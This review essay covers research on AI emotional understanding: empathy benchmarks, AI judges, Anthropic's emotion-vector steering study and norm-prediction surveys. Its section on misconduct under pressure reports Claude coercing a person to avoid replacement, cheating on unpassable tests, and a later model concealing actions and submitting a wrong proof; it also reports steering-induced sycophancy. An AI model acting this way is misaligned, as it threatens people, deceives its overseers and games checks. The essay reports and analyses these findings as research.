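The best model in FACET gets 64 percent right, whereas the models that Schlegel and colleagues tested averaged 81 percent on older psychological tests. Newer models are unlikely to have become worse at understanding people, so the difference is probably due to the tests.

One reason is the number of options. The older tests mostly offer four or five. For three of FACET's tasks, the model must choose from 62 emotion labels, many of them nearly synonyms, and about a third of those items require more than one label. In one item, Lucy, who is 18, walks in on her brother's classmates laughing at an old video of her performing a "princess show" in a bedsheet. The correct answer is shame and embarrassment, but the list also includes humiliation, which many people would think fits at least as well.

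Translation seems to be another. These are the average scores of all nine models:

| Task | Answer format | Chinese (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly expressed emotion | 62 labels | 60 | 51 |
| Hidden emotion | 62 labels | 47 | 29 |
| Predicted emotion | 62 labels | 48 | 43 |
| Best action | a few described actions | 64 | 64 |
| Severity of suicide risk | five levels | 57 | 54 |

The models were no worse at choosing the best action in English, which suggests that they don't simply understand people less well in that language. The losses are mostly in the tasks with one-word labels, which the researchers had selected partly for their relevance to how Chinese speakers express emotion. The biggest loss is on hidden emotions, where an odd phrase can obscure the hint. In one item, Mary has found out that her husband deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. She tells him that the two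 of them are chatting so happily, and asks, "do you want me to avoid it?" She presumably means that she could leave them alone together, but the phrasing is unnatural in English. The researchers checked the items by back-translation, translating them back into the original language and comparing the two versions. This catches changes of meaning but can easily miss stilted sentences.

The items are also meant to be hard. Experts designed templates, OpenAI's o3 and Claude-Sonnet-4 drafted the items, and the experts rewrote and filtered the drafts. For openly expressed emotions, they deliberately kept items with some misleading information. Trick questions lowered scores in Sabour and colleagues' test too.

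Some of the answers are debatable as well. In one item, you are the best man at a wedding and saw the groom being promiscuous at his bachelor party. The day before the wedding, the bride, who is also a close friend, asks whether you noticed anything unusual. The answer marked correct is to advise her to postpone the ceremony if she still has serious doubts. This supposedly avoids an accusation that might be wrong, since you don't know what the couple have agreed. But it leaves her question unanswered, and plenty of people would tell her what they saw or send her to ask the groom. Similarly, the models tend to rate suicide risk as more severe than the experts do, which may be a misreading or caution that their developers wanted.

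The researchers report no human baseline for FACET, so it can compare models with one another but can't show that they recognize emotions badly. If native English speakers also agreed with the key on only 38 percent of the hidden emotions, the models' low scores could mean that the items are hard. If the speakers agreed on 80 percent, the models would fall well short of people.

### Two replies to a hurt wife

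The quality of a reply is even harder to score. In one item, a woman took the day off on her wedding anniversary and made a candlelit dinner. Her husband came home at ten without a gift, although the week before he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. She smiled through the dinner but felt deeply hurt.

Doubao asked whether smiling through the meal had felt like having something stuck in her chest, and added, "He can remember a colleague's occasion, yet somehow forgot your most important day." GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of optional solutions. The researchers call GPT-5's approach a "solution-output mode".

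Doubao's reply is clearly better in one respect, because it picks out the detail that makes the evening so painful: her husband can remember such dates for other people. GPT-5's reply, as the researchers describe it, would suit almost any marital disappointment. But Doubao's reply takes her side based on one account and may leave her angrier, and by the next morning she might find advice on how to raise the subject more useful. Which reply is better depends partly on what she wants, and nobody can ask her because she is fictional.

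Gemini-2.5-Pro judged pairs of replies, including its own. The researchers removed the models' names and showed it each pair in both orders, since AI judges can favour an answer because of its position. Gemini could still have favoured its own style, but it ranked only third and seventh, so any such bias was probably small.

A bigger problem is how closely Gemini's judgments match people's. Bavaresco (2025) compared AI judges with human annotations in 20 datasets and found that the judges' reliability varied a lot with the property they were judging. The FACET researchers checked their candidate judges against three psychological experts on 75 questions, and Gemini had a kappa of 0.641 to GPT-5's 0.665. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more closely on four of the five qualities, but Gemini was well ahead on naturalness (0.570 against 0.429), which the researchers prioritised. A different judge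 might have produced a different ranking.

The judge's instructions also partly determine the result. They penalise stock phrases and English replies of more than 300 words, and for naturalness they discourage more than three suggestions. There is a good reason for the length rule. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, describes a notable bias towards longer answers among AI judges. But under these rules a long list of solutions will usually lose, whatever the user would have thought of it. The researchers who ran the test also observe that replies full of templates get lower ratings, and suggest that users find them inauthentic. However, the lower ratings follow largely from the instructions, and no users rated the replies.

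Many people may like empathic replies that follow a template. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 written by people. A single sequence of moves, such as validating the person's feelings and paraphrasing them, matched 83 to 90 percent of the AI replies, and 60 to 83 percent in a further sample. The human replies were more varied. Yet earlier research had found that people rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones, and Gueorguieva and colleagues propose that the template is the reason. Perhaps the template works well once but grates by the tenth conversation, which a test of single replies can't show.

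### Preference training and mimicry

The FACET researchers suggest that the gap between recognising an emotion and responding to it may arise because current training on human preferences rewards "stochastic empathy", meaning statistical mimicry of emotional language instead of real reasoning about emotions.

FACET compares nine finished models that differ in size, pretraining data and much else, so its results can't show that any one stage of training caused a difference between them. Kimi-k2 and Doubao, whose replies did best, presumably went through preference training too. A proper test would have the same judge rate replies from a single model before and after preference training.

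The results also don't fit the idea of mimicry very well. GPT-5 is the researchers' main example of formulaic empathy, but it is also among the best at recognising emotions. Similarly, a tired doctor who tells every patient "this must be very hard for you" may well know how hard it is. Kimi-k2 comes closest to looking like a mimic, since its replies rank near the top while its recognition is mediocre, but it would be hasty to call it one because its low recognition scores may owe a lot to the labels.

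A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 recognises the hurt but, by default, treats it as a problem to solve. The researchers could test this by telling it to answer as a friend would, briefly and without lists. If its replies improved a great deal, GPT-5 would already have the necessary information but fail to act on it without an instruction. Replies alone can't show whether a model uses that information as it writes, though research on emotion vectors (patterns of activity inside a model that track emotions) may help.

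### Longer conversations and real people

FACET evaluates one reply at a time, but comforting someone usually takes more than one. The original *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) tested recognition by asking models to predict how strongly characters in a dialogue felt various emotions. The third version, EQ-Bench 3, moved to role-plays of several turns about situations such as parenting, a troubled relationship or tension at work.

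Before each reply, the model has to write down what it and the others are feeling and thinking. Readers of the transcripts can then see whether a bad reply followed a misreading of the situation or an accurate reading. But, like a quiz, this also reminds the model to think about feelings. An AI judge, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, then compares the transcripts of two models on eight criteria. One of these is "appropriate validation and/or challenge for the scene", so a model can in principle win by disagreeing with the user. EQ-Bench leaves its separate scores for warmth out of the ranking. It cuts long answers short before comparing them, to reduce their advantage, but it still depends on a single judge's preferences.

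*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) instead collected judgements from the people in the conversations. Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with AI models about topics such as money, friends and politics. They marked changes in their mood and said what they would have liked the model to do. At each turn they also ranked three replies: the original, a second attempt that took their preferences into account, and one they had written themselves. The benchmark then tested how well eleven models, most of them newer than those in FACET, could predict these mood changes, preferences and rankings from the conversations.

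Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of eleven models at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, but it was right only 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was also the worst at answering yes-or-no questions about what the participant wanted the model to do. Five models, including GPT-5.4, tended slightly to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants, although for two of them this tendency was close to zero. One possible reason is that these models prefer polished AI prose to what people write for themselves.

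Lubrano and colleagues conclude that recognizing emotions, predicting preferences and writing good replies are largely independent skills. This agrees with FACET, and the participants' own reports are a better standard than a judge's instructions. But the evidence about recognition is weaker than it sounds, because ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141, where 1 is perfect, on exact matches with the emotions that participants reported. Such small differences are mostly noise, so a ranking based on them would look unrelated to the other skills even if the skills were related. The ratings of the models' own replies again came from a single AI judge, Mistral Large, which was also one of the models tested.

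Lubrano and colleagues also had three people predict the participants' preferences in seven of the conversations. The weakest got 50 percent right, no better than chance, and the strongest got 72 percent. The best model averaged 66.5 percent. Three people are far too few for a reliable baseline, but the spread suggests that predicting which reply someone wants is hard for people too, even after reading the whole conversation.

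## Representations of emotion inside a model

Researchers who can inspect a model's internal activity can look there for information about feelings instead of inferring it from the model's replies. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found a pattern of activity for each of 171 emotions and could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening these patterns.

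### How to obtain an emotion vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through a series of layers, each of which computes thousands of numbers called *activations*. An *emotion vector* is a direction in the space of these numbers. The further a text's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the emotion. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by a Stanford neuroscience group, compares the vectors to rulers.

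Sofroniew and colleagues made the vectors in four steps:

1. They had Claude write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion. There were 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about a frightened tenant had to convey fear through what she does, says and notices.
2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. For each story they averaged these from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear.
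3. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.
4. Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the main patterns of activity in emotionally neutral dialogues and removed them from the vectors.

If $\bar{a}_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, the third step is

$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar{a}_k$$

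If a model had only two activations, and stories about fear averaged (5, 2) while stories about all emotions averaged (3, 2), the vector for fear would be the difference, (2, 0). A new text with a higher first activation would then count as more fearful.

Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors might capture only the habits of Claude's fiction. The researchers therefore ran them over a large collection of other documents, and the passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the matching emotion. They also worked out which words each vector makes the model more likely to write, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" vector and "grief", "tears" and "lonely" for the "sad" vector.

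### Pleasantness and intensity

Similar emotions have similar vectors. Fear lies close to anxiety and joy close to excitement, while joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. The dimension along which the vectors differ most accounts for about a quarter of the variation. It runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, so it roughly measures pleasantness (psychologists call it *valence*). The second dimension accounts for about 15 percent and separates calm states such as serenity from intense ones such as outrage (*arousal*). For 45 of the emotions, the researchers could compare the vectors with people's ratings from an older study. The correlations were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity.

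Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even a simple model of word meanings might produce a similar map. Hollowell (2026) tested this possibility on Google's Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Before its first layer, Gemma looks up a fixed set of numbers for each token, whatever the context. Vectors made from these numbers alone correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.72 about two-thirds of the way through the model. For intensity, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67. So a good part of the map reflects which words appear in which stories, and the map is fairly weak evidence that a model understands anyone's situation.

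### Meaning, and whose emotion it is

A more demanding test changes the meaning of a message while hardly changing its words. In one example, a user says he feels really great because he has just taken 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol and his pain is gone, and he asks for help getting more. A second version raises the dose to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening. The early layers show no clear difference between the two versions, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, especially just before Claude's reply. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, describes a version in which the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose gradually increases.

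Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vector as the model's assessment of the situation. It doesn't reflect the user's tone, which is equally cheerful in both versions, or his feelings, since he isn't terrified. They think the vectors represent whichever emotion matters most for the text the model is processing or about to write, whether that emotion belongs to the user, Claude or a character in a story.

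Other tests also suggest that the representations track meaning rather than single words. When a user says that he is *not* feeling a certain emotion, the early layers still respond to the emotion word, but the activity falls almost to zero by the later layers. When a user announces a big anniversary party, the "happy" vector is less active if the user has just said that the marriage has been hard lately, although the sentence about the party is the same.

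A model that confused the user's mood with the mood of its own reply would answer an angry customer angrily. To test for this, researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different mood from the user's, such as a complaint that Claude's last answer was a waste of time. The activity of emotion vectors just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content (r = 0.87) better than their activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). In all eight cases, the "loving" vector became more active as Claude's turn began.

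The researchers also had a model write dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. Claude used one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, pointing in almost unrelated directions, for the other person's. Both sets work the same way whether the speakers are a user and Claude or "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers found no set reserved for Claude's character, though they can't rule one out.

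### Steering preferences and flattery

The evidence so far shows that Claude's activations contain information about emotion, but not that Claude uses it. To test whether it does, Sofroniew and colleagues used *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. If the model's behaviour changes in a way that fits the emotion the vector represents, the vector has some causal influence on that behaviour.

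The first experiment measured stated preferences by having Claude choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude processed the description of an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. By the standard Elo formula, if Claude had chosen an activity half the time over an equally rated one, it would choose that activity about 77 percent of the time after the "blissful" increase and 15 percent after the "hostile" decrease.

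The researchers had already measured how closely each vector's ordinary activity correlated with Claude's preferences. Across the 35 vectors they steered with, these correlations predicted the effects of steering very well (r = 0.85), so the effects are unlikely to come merely from disturbing the model. However, the steering was strong, at half the typical size of the activations. Claude also only had to pick a letter, so the experiment provides little evidence about what it would give up to do one activity instead of another.

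Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. Steering it away from these emotions made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believes that his paintings predict disasters. By default, Claude politely suggests that he is remembering the hits and forgetting the misses, and proposes sealing a dated painting with a witness. Steered strongly towards "loving", it calls the paintings a gift and encourages him to paint with intention. Steered strongly away from "loving", it makes much the same arguments as it does by default, but more bluntly.

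The "loving" reply only seems kinder, since the man has said he is now scared to paint disasters. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers aim for the manner of a trusted adviser, who disagrees honestly but warmly. Their experiment shows that forcing a model to be warmer tends to make it agree more, but not that warm, honest disagreement is impossible. It also concerns beliefs that are very probably false, not social sycophancy, the milder habit of protecting a user's face in ordinary advice.

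### Misconduct under pressure

Some of Anthropic's experiments put a model under pressure and give it a chance to misbehave. In one scenario, Claude plays an office assistant that is about to be replaced and could coerce the person responsible. In another, it has to write a program that passes a set of tests that can't be passed honestly. The table shows how often Claude misbehaved, with steering at 5 percent of the typical activation size.

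| Steering | Coercion (%) | Cheating on one programming task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |

Across seven programming tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when pushed strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when pushed strongly towards it. The coercion figures come from an early version of the model, because the finished version too often detects that it is being tested.

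Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced coercion, and steering away from "nervous" increased it, as if some nervousness had been holding the model back. Whether an emotion is unpleasant therefore doesn't explain the results by itself. The effects also didn't always show in the text, so someone who judged the model's state only from its tone could miss them. When the researchers steered Claude away from "calm", it wrote in capitals and talked openly about cheating, but when they steered it towards "desperate", it sometimes cheated with no trace of emotion in its reasoning.

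### Emotions or situations?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests instead that a vector made from stories about desperation may pick out a type of situation, such as running out of options, because people describe situations in emotional language. In texts about such situations, people often take extreme measures, and the model continues the pattern. The vector would then be a proxy for whatever drives the behaviour.

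The composed cheating is part of Peiris's evidence, since a model driven by desperation ought to sound desperate. But desperate people can also act calmly, especially if they have something to hide. Peiris also cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model trying to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model made genuine attempts and fell when it settled for a trivial trick. Vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented the wrong proof. Peiris thinks this makes sense if the vectors follow the situation of having something to hand in. However, this example doesn't separate the two explanations very well, because students can also feel satisfied when they hand in a wrong proof.

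More awkwardly, the same report found that steering towards pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards unpleasant ones made them rarer. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait rather than an emotion, also reduced them. Peiris suggests that both paranoia and perfectionism simply put the model in a careful frame. Different emotions may have different effects, as they do in people, but Peiris fairly objects that this answer makes the emotional explanation hard to refute.

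Anthropic's report gives some measurements from episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, but not of the emotion vectors. Peiris proposes measuring those too. If the emotion vectors were flat while patterns related to concealment were strongly active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. It could still be right to call them emotion vectors, since the result would show only that they don't cover concealment.

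The dispute matters less than it seems for whether models have information about feelings, because psychologists also tie emotions to situations, as the STEU's answer key does. The two explanations make different predictions when people feel differently about the same event, for example when one director is humiliated by a correction and another is privately relieved. Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence on such cases from passages they wrote in which two people feel different emotions. When the text later referred back to either person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. Those passages name the emotions, so a better test would use passages from which the model had to infer them.

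### Other models

Hollowell's replication followed Anthropic's published method as closely as possible. Anthropic released neither its code nor its stories, so Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new ones. The resulting emotion map for Gemma resembled Claude's, but its intensity dimension was less stable and appeared clearly only in the later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions.

Hollowell used a version of Gemma that had been pretrained but not post-trained, so learning to predict text was enough to produce the map. Sofroniew and colleagues applied their vectors to Claude before and after post-training and found similar patterns of activity, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made Claude more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful", but the representations remained. This is direct evidence that a system can keep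 what it has learned even when later rewards don't target it.

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found the pleasantness dimension in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. These are the best values from dozens of layers, so they are slightly inflated. Results for the intensity dimension depended heavily on which model wrote the stories. With stories by Gemma, the correlations reached 0.45 and 0.41, but with stories by Apertus they stayed at or below 0.21. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that five families of small models arrange 21 emotions in similar ways, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92.

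Hollowell also cautions against reading the vectors word by word. For 90 of the 171 emotions, the strongest response in a large collection of documents fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the". Among 148 strongly activating documents that contained the emotion's name, the strongest response fell on that name in only 9. The vectors find emotional passages quite well, and clearly not by detecting keywords, but the word with the strongest response is often uninformative.

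Evidence that other models *use* such vectors is weaker. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering a model along a line from anger to joy. Three raters who didn't know which text was which judged that the tone changed as intended, but steering towards anger also made the text incoherent.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) extracted emotion vectors from two very small Qwen models. Eight vectors contained enough information to classify tweets as positive or negative with about 90 percent accuracy. Removing them from the models lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with an equally large effect on the activations. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was not statistically reliable. The vectors may still be useful to the models, which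 may carry the same information in other forms, but the results show that a researcher can read information out of a model that the model barely relies on. This is why Anthropic's steering experiments matter so much. The results of those experiments on preferences, flattery and misconduct still need confirmation from outside the company.

### Representing an emotion and having one

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that its internal representations of emotion concepts cause it to express itself and behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. They stress that this doesn't imply any subjective experience. Similarly, a novelist can represent a character's terror in detail, and let it determine every line the character speaks, without being terrified.

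Unlike people, Claude has no heartbeat or hormones, and some theorists hold that emotions fundamentally result from bodily states. A person who gets devastating news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas Claude's emotion vectors follow the passage it is working on. The researchers looked for a lasting record of each speaker's mood and trained a detector that seemed to work on their own dialogues, but the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little discernible emotional content. A language model can look back at earlier text, however, so it may not need a lasting mood to behave consistently. The experiments could not have settled whether Claude feels anything, and these differences don't settle it either.

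Unlike test scores, experiments on Claude's internal representations show that its information about emotions affects what it does even when nobody has asked about feelings. However, most of the steering experiments changed the emotion that Claude's own character acts out, and making that character act desperate is quite different from making it care that someone else is desperate.

The coercion test shows the difference. The "desperate" vector was strongly active while Claude processed a man's frightened plea for secrecy. Claude represented his fear, then used it as leverage when it threatened him.

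## Predicting everyday etiquette in one country and in many

Rudeness depends on what people consider rude, so a survey can provide the correct answers for a test of etiquette. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used a survey to test how well models predict what Americans find appropriate. The models' estimates came closer to the average opinion than almost every participant's own rating did. In 2026 three members of the group repeated the test for 90 societies, with much worse results.

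### What Americans find appropriate

The American survey combined 37 behaviours, such as flirting, belching and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church. This made 555 scenarios, including some odd ones like bringing a dog to a job interview. In January 2023, 555 people each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

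The researchers gave the models a different task, which was to imagine people from the United States rating a scenario and estimate the average rating, with up to two decimals. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average ratings from one scenario to the next (R² = 0.89), and GPT-5's accounted for 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, at 82 percent. Some of this variation is easy to predict, since fighting in church will obviously be rated lower than reading in one's own room.

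To compare a model with individual people, Strimling and colleagues calculated how far each was from the average rating:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} |g_s - m_s|$$

Here $m_s$ is the average rating of scenario $s$, and $g_s$ is either the model's estimate of that average or the person's own rating. People could only give whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates and repeated the comparison.

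| Model | Average error | People beaten (%) | People beaten, rounded estimates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-5 has a higher R² than GPT-4.5 but also a larger average error. This is possible because R² doesn't reflect some kinds of error. For example, a model that rated everything one point too low would still have a perfect R².

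### Why an average is easier to predict than it looks

Suppose four people rate three scenarios, and a model estimates the averages. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Phone call on a bus | Singing in the park | Eating in class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Dev | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Average rating | 4 | 6 | 3 | |
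| Model's estimate | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The model doesn't match the average exactly in any scenario, while Ann and Dev both match it for eating in class. The model still has the lowest error because it is never far off. Ben has the highest error, but he was asked for his own opinion, not to predict the average. He may know that most people mind phone calls more than he does and mind eating in class less.

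A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, including some who complain about phone calls and others who don't mind them. If it combines many such views, their quirks largely cancel out, whereas one person's view keeps its quirks.

The size of this advantage can be estimated from the survey's margins of error, which imply that ratings of a typical scenario have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a single person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average, and the mean rating of $n$ randomly chosen people is off by about

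$$\frac{1.6}{\sqrt{n}}$$

By this rough calculation, GPT-4.5 did about as well as the combined opinion of five or six random Americans, and GPT-5 about as well as that of four. That is a good result for a system with no first-hand experience of everyday situations, but beating all 555 participants makes it sound more superhuman than it is.

Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, remarks that the test favours humans because typical human answers define what is correct. This is true of humans as a group, but the test puts individuals at a disadvantage, since every personal opinion that departs from the average counts as an error.

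Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ. They defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a shared standard more than their personal taste, so each participant was in effect estimating the same thing as the model. This argument has some merit, because people often call a thing inappropriate that they don't personally mind. But it would be better to have people predict the average too, as the researchers suggest for future work. People would probably predict it much better than their own ratings imply.

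### Errors that the models share

When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. Chance errors in the survey averages account for a little of this, because they make every model look wrong in the same way, but the survey's margins of error are too small to explain most of it.

All four models overrated kissing at the movies, which people gave 4.6 on average. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books show romantic kisses in cinemas too often and the annoyance of people sitting nearby too rarely. All four models also underrated mumbling at the movies, giving it less than 2, while people gave it 4.0. Mumbling usually sounds like a fault, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

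Three of the models also badly underestimated how appropriate participants found reading in church. The participants probably pictured someone reading hymns and scripture, while the models' low estimates would fit reading a novel. GPT-5 overestimated the rating.

The researchers think such errors may mark a limit to what a system can learn about social life from text alone. That is possible, but "read in church" is also a very short description, and a system that knows a lot about churches could still assume the wrong kind of reading. Adding "from a hymn book" would show which explanation is right. The other three models did not share GPT-4.5's largest error, which was to rate waving to a friend in one's own room almost 5 points too low. They rated it between 0.1 and 1.1 points too high.

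### How etiquette became a yes-or-no question

Before these surveys, researchers mostly tested models on written rules of etiquette from around the world. EtiCor, from 2023, contains about 36,000 norms from five regions, covering topics such as dining, visits, travel and business. Models judge whether each norm is acceptable in a given region. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, found that GPT-4o-mini answered 74 percent of these questions correctly. Its scores ranged from 69 percent for Latin America to 76 for India and East Asia. It scored 74 for North America and Europe, so it was not clearly better on Western norms.

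*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) turned etiquette rules into about 2,600 short stories covering 75 countries. The rules came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with people from each community. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories without naming the country. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the Atlas, this is wrong in Egypt, where leaving a little food signals abundance and shows appreciation.

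The test-taker is given either the rule, the country with an abstract value such as respect for the host's effort, or only the country. They then judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. When given the rule, the best models of the time scored below 82 percent, while two graduate students scored 95.6 percent.

Newer models do much better when they have the rule. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 93 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 90 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. These fall to 65 and 56 percent when the models see only the country, but much of the drop comes from a flaw in the test rather than ignorance of local manners.

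In about 30 percent of the stories, the right answer is "neither" because the test's makers paired the story with a rule that doesn't apply to it. A test-taker who sees only the country, and not the rule, has no way to work this out. Gemini got none of these items right.

For the remaining stories, Singh and colleagues made the models label each one acceptable or unacceptable. When the models were told only the country, Gemini was right about 94 percent of the time and Luna about 78 percent, averaged over the two kinds of story. So Gemini, at least, has a good deal of information about the kind of rules found in etiquette guides.

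*Cultural Compass* (2026) used NormAd's rules to test how models behave rather than what they judge acceptable. Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o all broke some of the rules in their own replies to users, though less often for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. These models are fairly old, but the result is a reminder that a model's score for judging etiquette doesn't necessarily predict how well it follows etiquette itself.

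### Ninety societies

Guidebook rules also differ from country to country, so they can't show whether a model knows that the same behaviour is fine in one place and offensive in another. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested this with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in 10 situations) on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The survey appeared in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*.

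The researchers first had GPT-5 estimate the average rating of every scenario in every society and looked for patterns in the results. Those patterns could have been flukes, so in April 2026 the researchers publicly registered two predictions before collecting any estimates from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They predicted that these models would understate the differences between societies and would do better on behaviours that people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

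The comparison covers both the pattern and the size of the differences between societies. Suppose the average ratings for arguing at a party are −1 in society A, 0 in B and +1 in C. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5 gets the pattern exactly right but makes the differences half as large as they are. If it instead estimates +1, 0 and −1, the differences are the right size but the model reverses the pattern.

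| Model | Size of differences between societies (% of survey) | Pattern across societies (r) | Pattern across scenarios within a society (r) | Respondents beaten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58 |

The models were good at predicting which scenarios a given society approves of, but poor at predicting which societies approve of a given scenario. The survey's researchers observe in *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* that people across cultures mostly agree about everyday behaviour, with subtle variations. A model can therefore predict approval in any one society quite well by knowing what people approve of nearly everywhere.

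The last column gives the share of a society's respondents whose ratings were further from the society's average than the model's estimates, averaged over the 90 societies. GPT-5 beat 99 percent of people in the American study but only 55 percent here, with results for individual societies ranging from 5 to 94 percent. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different scenarios and scales, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

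Noise in the survey can't explain the weak correlations in the table's middle column, since perfect estimates would have reached a correlation of about 0.90. The differences between societies also seem to follow learnable rules. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple theory of moral concerns predicts 76 percent of the variation in norms about 19 behaviours across 42 societies, although these behaviours are more contentious than everyday ones such as reading a newspaper.

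The samples are a more serious limitation. On average 70 percent of a society's respondents were students, so the ratings for a country such as Japan typically come from young people who answer online questionnaires. However, when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students specifically and compared its estimates with the students' ratings, the average correlation across societies was still only 0.30.

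### What the models miss, and where

Weak information partly justifies understating the differences. A forecaster who can barely tell which societies are stricter should keep her estimates near the world average. If her estimates correlate with the truth at $r$, she minimises her squared error by letting them vary $r$ times as much as the truth does. The models' correlations were about 0.27, so their estimates should have varied roughly a quarter as much as the survey averages, but they varied almost half as much. The models' main failing is therefore that their estimates only weakly track which societies are stricter, and exaggerating the same pattern would increase their errors.

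For 16 societies, the researchers translated the questions into a language of the survey there. With these prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated differences 82 percent as large as the measured ones, up from 41 percent in English, but the correlation with the measured pattern rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. The correlation rose slightly more for the other models. None of the four models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic, although people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

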